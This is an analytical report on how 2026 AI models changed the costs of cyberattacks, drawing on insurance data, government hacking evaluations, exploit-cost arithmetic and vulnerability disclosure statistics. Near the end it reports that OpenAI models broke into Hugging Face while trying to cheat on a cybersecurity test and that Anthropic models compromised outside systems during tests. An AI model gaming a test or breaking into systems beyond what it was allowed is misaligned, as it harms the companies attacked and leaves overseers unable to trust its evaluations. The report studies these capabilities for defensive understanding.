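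Insurance claims can rise without a rise in hacking, because some involve no attack. At-Bay's overall claim frequency rose 7% in 2025, but ransomware and fraud claims were stable. Much of the increase came from legal liability claims, which rose 70%. About a third of those cited a California privacy law that lawyers now use against firms with tracking software on their websites.

Insurers also pay only part of what an incident costs. In NetDiligence's data, payouts covered 32% of the total, and 27% at large companies, according to Carrier Management (2025). Policies have limits, and the policyholder pays the deductible, which is the first part of each loss. Incidents that cost less than the deductible may never lead to a claim. Verizon (2026) studied about 70,000 American claims and found a recorded payout for only about 38,000 of them. Claims data therefore probably undercount small losses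 from email fraud.

Insured firms differ from uninsured ones in ways that affect their exposure to exploits. Chubb scans its policyholders' systems and alerts those with severe flaws. It credits this programme with the fall in exploit claims from 22% to 9%, though it has no comparison with similar firms that received no alerts. If the programme did work, uninsured firms are probably more exposed to exploits than Chubb's figures suggest. At-Bay and Coalition also sell security services, which gives them a reason to publish figures that favour those services. At-Bay, for example, reports that no customer of its monitoring service made a claim over Akira, but doesn't say how many claims it would have expected from them.

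About 14% of At-Bay's attack claims began at a vendor or client of the policyholder, and these cost an average of $145,000. The figures don't show how many of those attacks started with an exploit.

Espionage is almost entirely missing from insurance data. An insurer can pay for investigators and new computers, but a government has no bill to submit when a foreign intelligence service reads its correspondence, and a company may not learn for years that a design was stolen. Spies are among the attackers most likely to use zero-days, so insurance data are weakest where better exploits may matter most.

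## How much has AI cut the cost of each way in?

During 2026, AI sharply reduced the effort needed to write exploits and to move through a network after a break-in. The first change makes software flaws more attractive relative to stolen passwords, but the second doesn't, because criminals who log in with a password also have to move through the network. AI has also made phishing, phone fraud and searching stolen files easier.

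### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its expert-level exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

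A real attack combines many such skills, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

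AISI has since built harder networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

| Simulated network | Design | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak protection; the attack starts inside | Mythos Preview (later version) 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
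| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine; the attack starts inside | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10; Claude Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines; the attack starts outside, facing one vulnerable website | Kimi K3.1 Pro 1 of 10; Claude Mythos 5 none |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 none of 12 each |

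Zero Energy is the closest of these to a well-run company, because a security review had found no way through it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

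A criminal with the public version of the model would find this harder. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters because models have barely improved at avoiding detection. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra evaded security tools in 52% of attempts, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Lohn's calculation, the risk of detection stops attackers who learn from their failures.

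The Last Ones and Doing Life also start after the attacker has got in. They measure work that a ransomware group has to do whether it entered with a password, a phone call or an exploit. AI that succeeds on them therefore makes every kind of break-in easier to finish, but doesn't make exploits more attractive than the other methods.

AI hacking ability has improved faster than AISI estimated. The institute tracks the longest task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend.

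### Was the jump in exploit writing real?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued in the spring that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, since GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and caused no disaster when it was released.

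Part of the disagreement came from a mix-up between two versions of the model. Some testers had used an early Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, so those tests couldn't separate them.

Harder tests show differences between models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in a browser component and measures how close it gets to running its own commands. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 38.1.

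Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies with access found many more than before, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use, so some of the increase could come from searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools, and their lead developer saw no sign that the new model found more, though the maintainers said it raised few false alarms.

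Newer models have gone further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges that the company set with OpenAI, using current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. At the same price per unit of text, Astra's successful runs would also have cost much less than Sol's.

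### Open-weight models

Criminals may not have unrestricted access to the strongest models, but they can download open-weight ones, which anyone can run and modify. Developers can't monitor how these models are used or take them back. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading ones four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

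Some of them were also far cheaper. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek didn't get as far through that network as the closed models did. But on tasks that DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

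Kimi K3.1 Pro then made the abilities of June's closed models available to anyone with enough computing power. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government assessment in July, when top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still found it level with Mythos 5 on the three harder networks, and Faisal reports that it refused none of the tasks.

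Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life, where 3 in 10 attempts worked, and $420 on Doing Life Advanced, where 1 in 10 did. Both sums are negligible compared with the average ransom payment, which is in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

AISI did not test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on other open-weight models. It reports tests on flaws that had no public description or fix, so the models couldn't have looked up the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 at attack, GLM-5.3 scored 0.59, Qwen3.8 Max 0.53, Kimi K3 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.13. The open-weight models were close to one of Anthropic's best. However, the researchers used just five pieces of software, chosen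 from their own areas of expertise, so the ranking could easily change with a different selection.

### What can a beginner do with AI?

Newcomers are likely to add to the number of attacks, so AI's effect on unskilled people may matter more than its effect on experts. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure the effect on unskilled people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three multi-step attacks, which covered working through a network, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not.

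Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished an attack were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped mainly by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue, and less by helping with every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a request turned down, and 40% of those refused needed at least three follow-ups.

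The trial was out of date within months. RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets an Anthropic model run commands and work through a task on its own. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants were given eight hours. The researchers included no real security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stalled.

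The later study used newer models and had them do the work themselves instead of advising a person, so comparing the studies doesn't show how much each change contributed. The researchers also ran Claude Code themselves, so the study doesn't show how well novices would have done. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

Neither study included a defender, and neither tested choosing a victim or collecting a payment, which a novice criminal would also have to do.

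### From a cheap suspicion to a usable exploit

Low prices for AI hacking can refer to quite different products. Pesoli and colleagues' formula, given earlier, covers the cost of an exploitable flaw. A shorter version gives the cost of a flaw that somebody has only confirmed:

cost per confirmed flaw = (C_G + C_V) / (N × p)

When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for flaws, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as real, so p, the fraction of suspicions that are genuine, was about 20%.

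Suppose the search cost $10,000 and an expert spent an hour checking each report at $150 an hour (these figures are invented). Checking all 112 reports would cost $16,800, bringing the total to about $1,220 per confirmed flaw. If the search were free, each flaw would cost about $760. If the search still cost $10,000 but the model were right half the time, it would need only 44 reports to yield the same 22 flaws, and each would cost about $755. Fewer false alarms can save as much as free computing, and Epoch AI thinks they account for most of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws.

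Headlines about the price of a single flaw tend to leave out the cost of failed runs. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000, and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the most famous one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each flaw cost on average at most about $420 to $830 to find, not counting the cost of checking it.

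A working exploit costs even more. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test version with security features removed, and Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them. GPT-6 Astra later wrote an exploit for another common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. A complete attack would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

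Human labor also remains part of the cost. Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 said in May that someone still had to direct the models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's unaided success on Zero Energy suggests that the need for direction has since shrunk.

Attackers who use known flaws avoid much of this expense. The vendor has already confirmed the flaw, and its fix often gives clues about where to look, so the attacker pays mainly for the exploit. Exploit writing is also the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest jump. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to depend on code written by better programmers, while Claude Code can now write it on request. AI has therefore probably cut the cost of exploiting known flaws more reliably than that of exploiting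 new ones, and exploits for known flaws compete most directly with stolen passwords.

### Software that few people use

An exploit for an obscure program used to be a poor investment. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why with a simple formula for criminals who want money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

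The cost of an exploit doesn't fall in proportion to the program's number of users. Suppose each victim brings in $2. An exploit that costs $50,000 needs 25,000 victims to break even, so attacking a program with 10,000 users would lose money. If the exploit costs $1,000, 500 victims are enough.

To see whether AI had reached that point, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three serious ones. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time spent checking its reports. At half an hour per report and $100 an hour, the low end of the range that Pesoli and colleagues use, checking would have added $2,700. The total would then be $990 per serious flaw, or at least about a dollar for each user of the affected extension.

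Carlini and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that such attacks were not yet worth the cost. For comparison, companies with millions of users were paying researchers an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws.

Searching for flaws and checking them have both become cheaper since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't prove that its own findings worked, but newer models routinely write and test exploits, which removes much of the human checking. On tasks that both could do, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 98% less than Opus 4.5. If search and checking together now cost a tenth of what they did, finding and confirming a serious flaw in a small extension costs about $99, or ten cents per user. On cost alone, the 2025 conclusion no longer holds for programs whose users are worth even modest sums to a criminal.

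Attackers' earnings are harder to judge. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a model controlled a victim's browser and filled in a $500 transfer on a bank's website, using about $3 of computing. In practice, the bank would have asked the customer to confirm a payment to a new recipient. Such safeguards limit what an attacker can earn from each victim, even if exploits get cheaper.

As in Böhme and Moore's model, the added victims would mostly be firms that have closed the other ways in but rely on a small supplier's program. Flaws in such programs may also go unfixed for a long time. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the extensions' developers, and only one replied.

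### Deception, stolen data and ransom negotiation

Generic phishing emails cost almost nothing to send before AI, so AI could save attackers little on them. It makes more difference to messages tailored to one person, which someone used to have to write. Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that models could already match human experts at writing such messages by 2025. A criminal with access to a mailbox could have a model read past conversations and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's style. Email filters and cautious recipients can still stop these messages.

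AI could cut the cost of phone impersonation much more. A human caller can deceive only one help desk at a time, and a synthetic voice would remove that limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest that criminals could build fake voices and videos from recordings on a victim's computer, but they didn't test this or estimate its cost. The effect would probably be largest for companies that rely on cloud systems, where phone impersonation is already a more common way in than exploits. Investment scams also depend on weeks of conversation, but AI would replace forced labour there, so the saving depends on how much the criminals spend on the people they hold.

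Carlini and colleagues' best measurements are of sorting stolen data. They searched about half a million emails from employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An ordinary scanning tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with nearly 70% of its results correct. Cheap language models cost $60 to $100 and found more than 600, with over 95% correct. One theft can yield about twice as many passwords this way, which makes password attacks cheaper too.

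Finding secrets suitable for blackmail was more expensive. A stronger model correctly identified an employee's affair from his emails, but using it to process the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. The results also depend on the source of the data. In a search of a million random web images, at about a cent each, the researchers found 12 with real financial information, or about $830 each. A company's own files are much more likely to be worth searching.

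Negotiating a ransom is mostly an exchange of written messages, which suits AI well. But saving a negotiator a few hours adds little to the profit from a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars. Attackers would gain more by handling more victims with the same staff, or by having a model read the stolen financial records to work out how much a company can afford.

### Relative and absolute costs

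Attackers may still choose the same way in if every cost falls at once. In the 1,000-firm example, a criminal pays $2,000 to enter with a password, $4,000 with a known flaw and $50,000 with a new one, and earns $30,000 from each victim before subtracting the cost of entry.

| What AI does (invented figures) | By password | By known flaw | By new flaw | Total attacks | Share using an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
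| Nothing | 600 | 150 | 0 | 750 | 20% |
| Cuts only password costs by 80% | 600 | 150 | 0 | 750 | 20% |
| Cuts every entry cost by 80% | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Cuts only exploit costs by 80% | 300 | 450 | 250 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Raises earnings per victim to $55,000 | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 | 40% |

Cutting every entry cost by the same proportion leaves passwords cheaper than known flaws, so attackers don't switch methods. It still adds 250 victims, because new flaws become cheap enough to be profitable. Higher earnings have the same effect, as they did when ransomware spread. Cheaper movement through networks, better sorting of stolen data and more effective negotiation would all raise earnings. Cutting only password costs adds no victims, since criminals already use passwords wherever they work.

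The 2026 tests most resemble a mixture of the last two rows, with much cheaper exploits and cheaper work after entry. AI has made passwords cheaper too, but already stolen passwords cost little to begin with. In the example, if passwords stay at $2,000, criminals switch from passwords to known flaws only when the cost of known flaws falls by more than half. If AI also halves the price of a password, the cost of known flaws has to fall by more than three-quarters.

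## Did the flood of flaws found in 2026 lead to more exploitation?

In tests, AI made exploits much cheaper to write, but the tests don't show whether attackers used more of them. Public records of disclosed and exploited flaws are better evidence. Software makers and researchers published almost four times as many flaws in November 2026 as in February. Most counts show that attackers exploited slightly more flaws in the first half of the year than before, and many more from August, but disclosures grew much faster throughout.

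### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It let the makers of widely used software search their own products and open-source code for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had an equally strong model. Mosk lists twelve launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

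By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that progress was now limited by checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than by finding them.

Disclosures began to climb in March, when some partners were already using the model. Epoch AI (2026) counts high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software makers and open-source projects. Its monthly total reached about 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest before the announcement, and about 2,500 in July, five times the earlier high. Across all publishers and severities, CVEs rose from 4,417 in February to 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

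AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase in reported flaws. More people were looking for flaws, and publishers differ in what they count as one. In 2024, for example, the Linux project began assigning vulnerability identifiers to thousands of routine fixes.

### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk estimated how much of the rise came from access to the model by comparing firms that had it with firms that couldn't get it. The first group is the twelve launch partners and IBM. The second is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms had barred companies under Chinese control from its models, so none of them could join. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, he estimated

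log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access)

N is the number of flaws published in the firm's products that month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that changed disclosure at every firm. β measures the extra growth at firms with access, and was 0.784, an increase of about 120%. Glasswing firms had published an average of 29 flaws a month each, so this is about 36 more per firm each month.

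High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not limited to minor ones. Firms' own security teams went from about 4 credited finds a month to 32, which suggests that the model was producing new discoveries inside the firms. Mosk also checked whether firms were simply releasing old reports. The median wait between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas releasing a backlog would have lengthened it.

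The 120% increase depends heavily on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel, the increase was only about 40% and statistically borderline. That comparison covers just two months, ending in May, because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June. Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to everyone else in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from February, the increase he could attribute to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That is probably too low, since the separate change also includes the partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March.

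Chinese law could also have skewed the comparison. Since 2021 it has required firms to report flaws to the government within two days and has restricted what they can share abroad. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the Glasswing firms' relative growth look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this, as published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193.

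### More flaws, but no clear rise in attacks on them

Mosk checked whether attackers used the newly disclosed flaws by taking the date of the first known attack on each flaw from CISA's KEV catalogue and a larger list kept by VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers had used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms.

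The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of flaws that attackers used fell because the total grew, an effect called dilution, so the drop doesn't mean that attacks fell by two-thirds. For example, if the firms publish 350 flaws a month and attackers use 6.5 of them, the share is 1.9%. If the firms publish 770 and attackers still use 6.5, the share is 0.8%.

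So the extra flaws the model found were mostly ones that attackers weren't using. Finding them could still prevent harm if attackers would have found them later. Mosk calls this pre-emption and expects it to reduce zero-days, but the Glasswing firms still had about four a month. Attackers had probably prepared most of those attacks before April, so any effect would take longer to appear.

A public scoring system that predicts the chance of an attack rated the additional flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws also rose by about two-thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did, but attacks did not rise. This suggests that a shortage of exploits did not limit attacks on these products, and it fits Allodi and colleagues' work-averse attacker, who ignores a new exploit while the old one is still profitable. But counts of public exploit code overstate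 what attackers can use. VulnCheck (2026) found that published exploits for new flaws rose 16.5% in 2025, and that much of the growth was AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

Attacks on new flaws are so rare that Mosk's counts can't rule out a moderate change. For attacks within three months of publication, his margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of almost 40%. For attacks within one month, it includes a doubling. Attacks on Chinese firms' products also come to light slowly, which weakens the comparison with those firms. Among exploited flaws, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese firms, while the evidence for Glasswing firms typically appeared on the day of publication. In the main study window, attackers used only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months. Mosk calls the fall in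 the exploited share suggestive, not established.

Attackers also had worse tools than defenders for most of this period. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models at the time, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The first months of Glasswing therefore show what happens when defenders get a strong model first, not what happens once both sides have one.

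### Fixes that nobody installs

Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders about as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But he observed when vendors released fixes, not when customers installed them. In Verizon's data, 35% of known-exploited flaws were still open on the affected machines after four weeks.

Disclosing a flaw can make it more dangerous for firms that install fixes slowly. In the 1,000-firm example, a criminal pays $50,000 to use a new flaw and $4,000 to use a known one. Publishing the flaw and its fix therefore makes it cheaper to attack every firm that doesn't update. Those firms may have been safe only because nobody had found the flaw. Firms that update quickly benefit, so the same programme could reduce harm for some firms and increase it for others.

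Many of the flaws were not yet public. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month, while Anthropic and its partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by late May. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not updating its public ledger of findings, which still had its original 1,611 entries although more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. Attackers can still exploit an unfixed flaw if they find it independently, and those with a similar model may well find it.

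### Attackers used many more flaws from August

By most counts, disclosures rose much faster than exploitation in the first half of 2026. The security firm Forescout (2026) reports that published flaws rose 51% from a year earlier, while additions to the KEV catalogue rose 11%, from 132 to 146. Cisco Talos (2026) reports increases of 49% and 13%. VulnCheck, using its own larger list, found 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reports a larger rise in exploited flaws, from 161 to 215, or 34%, still less than the rise in disclosures.

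The second half of the year looks different. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that CISA had added 246 flaws to the KEV catalogue by 30 September, one more than in all of 2025. By 27 November it had added 324, against 224 by the same date a year earlier. The next table combines monthly KEV figures from *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by the technology site KBY Technologies, with Epoch AI's counts of all CVEs.

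| Period | New CVEs, 2025 | New CVEs, 2026 | KEV additions, 2025 | KEV additions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 27,315 | 44,659 | 152 | 172 |
| August to November (KEV to 27 November) | 15,054 | 61,398 | 72 | 152 |

From January to July, disclosures rose 63% and KEV additions 13%. From August, disclosures were four times as high as a year earlier and KEV additions twice as high. CISA's KEV additions per 1,000 new CVEs fell again, from 4.8 to 2.5, but this time the number of exploited flaws rose too. Mosk's study missed almost all of the rise because it followed flaws published no later than August, and only up to May for some comparisons.

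The doubling partly reflects a quiet autumn in 2025, when CISA added just 10 flaws in most of November. The pace from August 2026 was about 55% higher than in the first seven months of the year. The catalogue was also growing before Mythos Preview existed. Monthly figures in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* add up to 186 for 2024 and 245 for 2025, a rise of 32%. At that rate, CISA would have added about 295 flaws in 2026 by 27 November, so the actual total of 324 is only about 10% above the earlier trend.

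CISA's KEV catalogue also omits many exploited flaws. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck recorded attacks on its deliberately vulnerable machines that used 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in the catalogue. The catalogue could therefore grow because attackers use more flaws or because CISA records a larger share of them.

The catalogue counts each exploited flaw only once, so more entries needn't mean more victims. CISA has marked 28 of the 2026 additions as used in ransomware, compared with 29 from the same part of 2025. The 2026 figure may rise, because newer entries have had less time to be marked. If it doesn't, the growth in exploited flaws probably came from spies, criminals who don't use ransomware, or ransomware groups whose use of these flaws nobody has reported.

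### Researchers moved to other software

Project Glasswing also produced measurable substitution, but among people who report flaws rather than attackers. Large software makers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for the first valid report of a flaw. Once the Glasswing firms' own teams had Mythos Preview, outsiders searching the same code were more likely to report flaws those teams had already found, and so earn nothing.

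Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected, based on researchers with no such background. They reported about two and a half times as many as expected in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were no more likely to stop work altogether.

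The percentages represent small numbers of flaws. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, a 57% drop means each found, on average, about one fewer flaw there every two years. By rough arithmetic from Mosk's averages, they each found about 0.7 more flaws elsewhere over the same period, a diversion ratio of about two-thirds. His separate estimate of their total output shows a rise, which would put the ratio above 1. Their finds in Glasswing code had also been falling gradually during 2025, so the model may not have caused the whole drop.

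Reports from outside researchers to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers who had not been credited in 2024. As they arrived, experienced researchers moved to less crowded software. Mosk doesn't say what tools the newcomers used, but public AI models may have helped some of them get started.

### Would attackers move too?

Attackers who search for zero-days have the same reason to look outside Glasswing firms' code, because a model may find a flaw first and a fix would make the exploit less valuable. Attackers who use known flaws have no such reason. A bounty goes only to the first person to report a flaw, while a criminal can profit from a published flaw on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. More disclosures therefore make the Glasswing firms' products less attractive to attackers who search for zero-days and possibly more attractive to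 those who use known flaws.

The KEV catalogue gives little evidence so far of a large shift in which products attackers target. KBY Technologies notes that additions covered 123 vendors in 2026, up from 92, and concludes that attackers are reaching further down the list of products. But a longer catalogue would cover more vendors even if attackers' preferences had not changed, and entries per vendor rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6.

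If attackers were leaving Glasswing firms' products, entries for those products should grow more slowly than the rest. Entries for five vendors with clear links to the programme (Microsoft, Cisco, Google, Apple and Linux) rose 39%, from 66 by late November 2025 to 92 a year later. Entries for all other vendors rose 47%, from 158 to 232. Cisco's entries rose from 7 to 22, more than half of the five vendors' increase, while the other four together grew by only 19%. The five vendors' slower growth could be an early sign of attackers moving away, but the difference is a few dozen flaws, and a single campaign against one Cisco product could account for much of the gap between Cisco and the other four.

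In VulnCheck's data, exploitation is more clearly concentrated on software from small developers. Content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, more than in the past. Many of these flaws were in WordPress plugins. Plugins often have few users, and Carlini and colleagues expected cheaper exploits to open up such software to attack. However, VulnCheck attributes much of the growth since 2024 to security firms that began assigning CVE identifiers to plugin flaws in large numbers. Attackers may have been using such flaws for years without anyone recording them.

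### Attackers are quicker to use newly disclosed flaws

According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known attack fell from 120 days for flaws first exploited in 2025 to 80 days for those first exploited in the first half of 2026. This suggests that attackers are getting faster, though the breakdown is more complicated.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
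|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The share of attacks that came on or before the day of publication fell, as did the share on flaws more than a year old. Attacks in the first month after publication grew the most in relative terms. In six months, attackers began using 75 flaws in that window, compared with 80 in all of 2025.

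This pattern would appear if exploits for known flaws had become easier to develop, and it fits the prediction from Allodi and colleagues' model that attackers would adopt new exploits sooner. But 75 flaws is a small number, and better monitoring would shorten the measured delay even if attackers moved no faster.

Recorded Future finds an average delay of 564 days but a median of 31. Its list is shorter than VulnCheck's, so the two medians cover different sets of flaws. Recorded Future's average is much higher than its median because attackers keep returning to old flaws. Of the 215 exploited flaws on its list, 53 predated 2025, including 17 from 2020 or earlier. One campaign used the same six tools with 13 flaws disclosed between 2016 and 2025.

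Old flaws can remain useful even to attackers with AI. Another Recorded Future report describes a Chinese-speaking group that used AI agents after breaking into web servers. The flaws it used or prepared to use to get in dated from 2019 to 2022.

Older flaws seem to make up a shrinking share of additions to the KEV catalogue. Forescout reports that 46% of additions in the first half of 2026 concerned flaws published before the year began. By late November, according to KBY Technologies, 29% carried an identifier from an earlier year. Part of that fall occurred because more 2026 flaws existed in November than in June. KBY Technologies also finds that flaws from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% of additions in 2025 to 13% in 2026, but some decline was likely anyway because those flaws were a year older.

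### Zero-day exploits written by AI

According to Forescout, Google reported in May 2026 what it judged to be the first known case of an attacker using an AI-generated exploit for a zero-day. For comparison, Forescout counts 54 zero-days that attackers used in the first half of the year.

In a second case, which involved no criminals, OpenAI reported in late July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI says the models chained at least three previously unknown flaws (zero-days) across the two companies' systems. Anthropic later reported that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, though without using complex flaws. The OpenAI case shows that AI could find and use zero-days against a real company by the summer, but it doesn't show whether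 attackers were doing so regularly.

There may have been more attacks than the one confirmed, because investigators often recover only part of an exploit and can't reliably tell from working code whether a person or a model wrote it. But if attackers had been using many more zero-days with AI's help, more attacks should have started before the flaws became public. VulnCheck's data show evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication for 116 flaws in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than the 2025 average of 128 per half-year.

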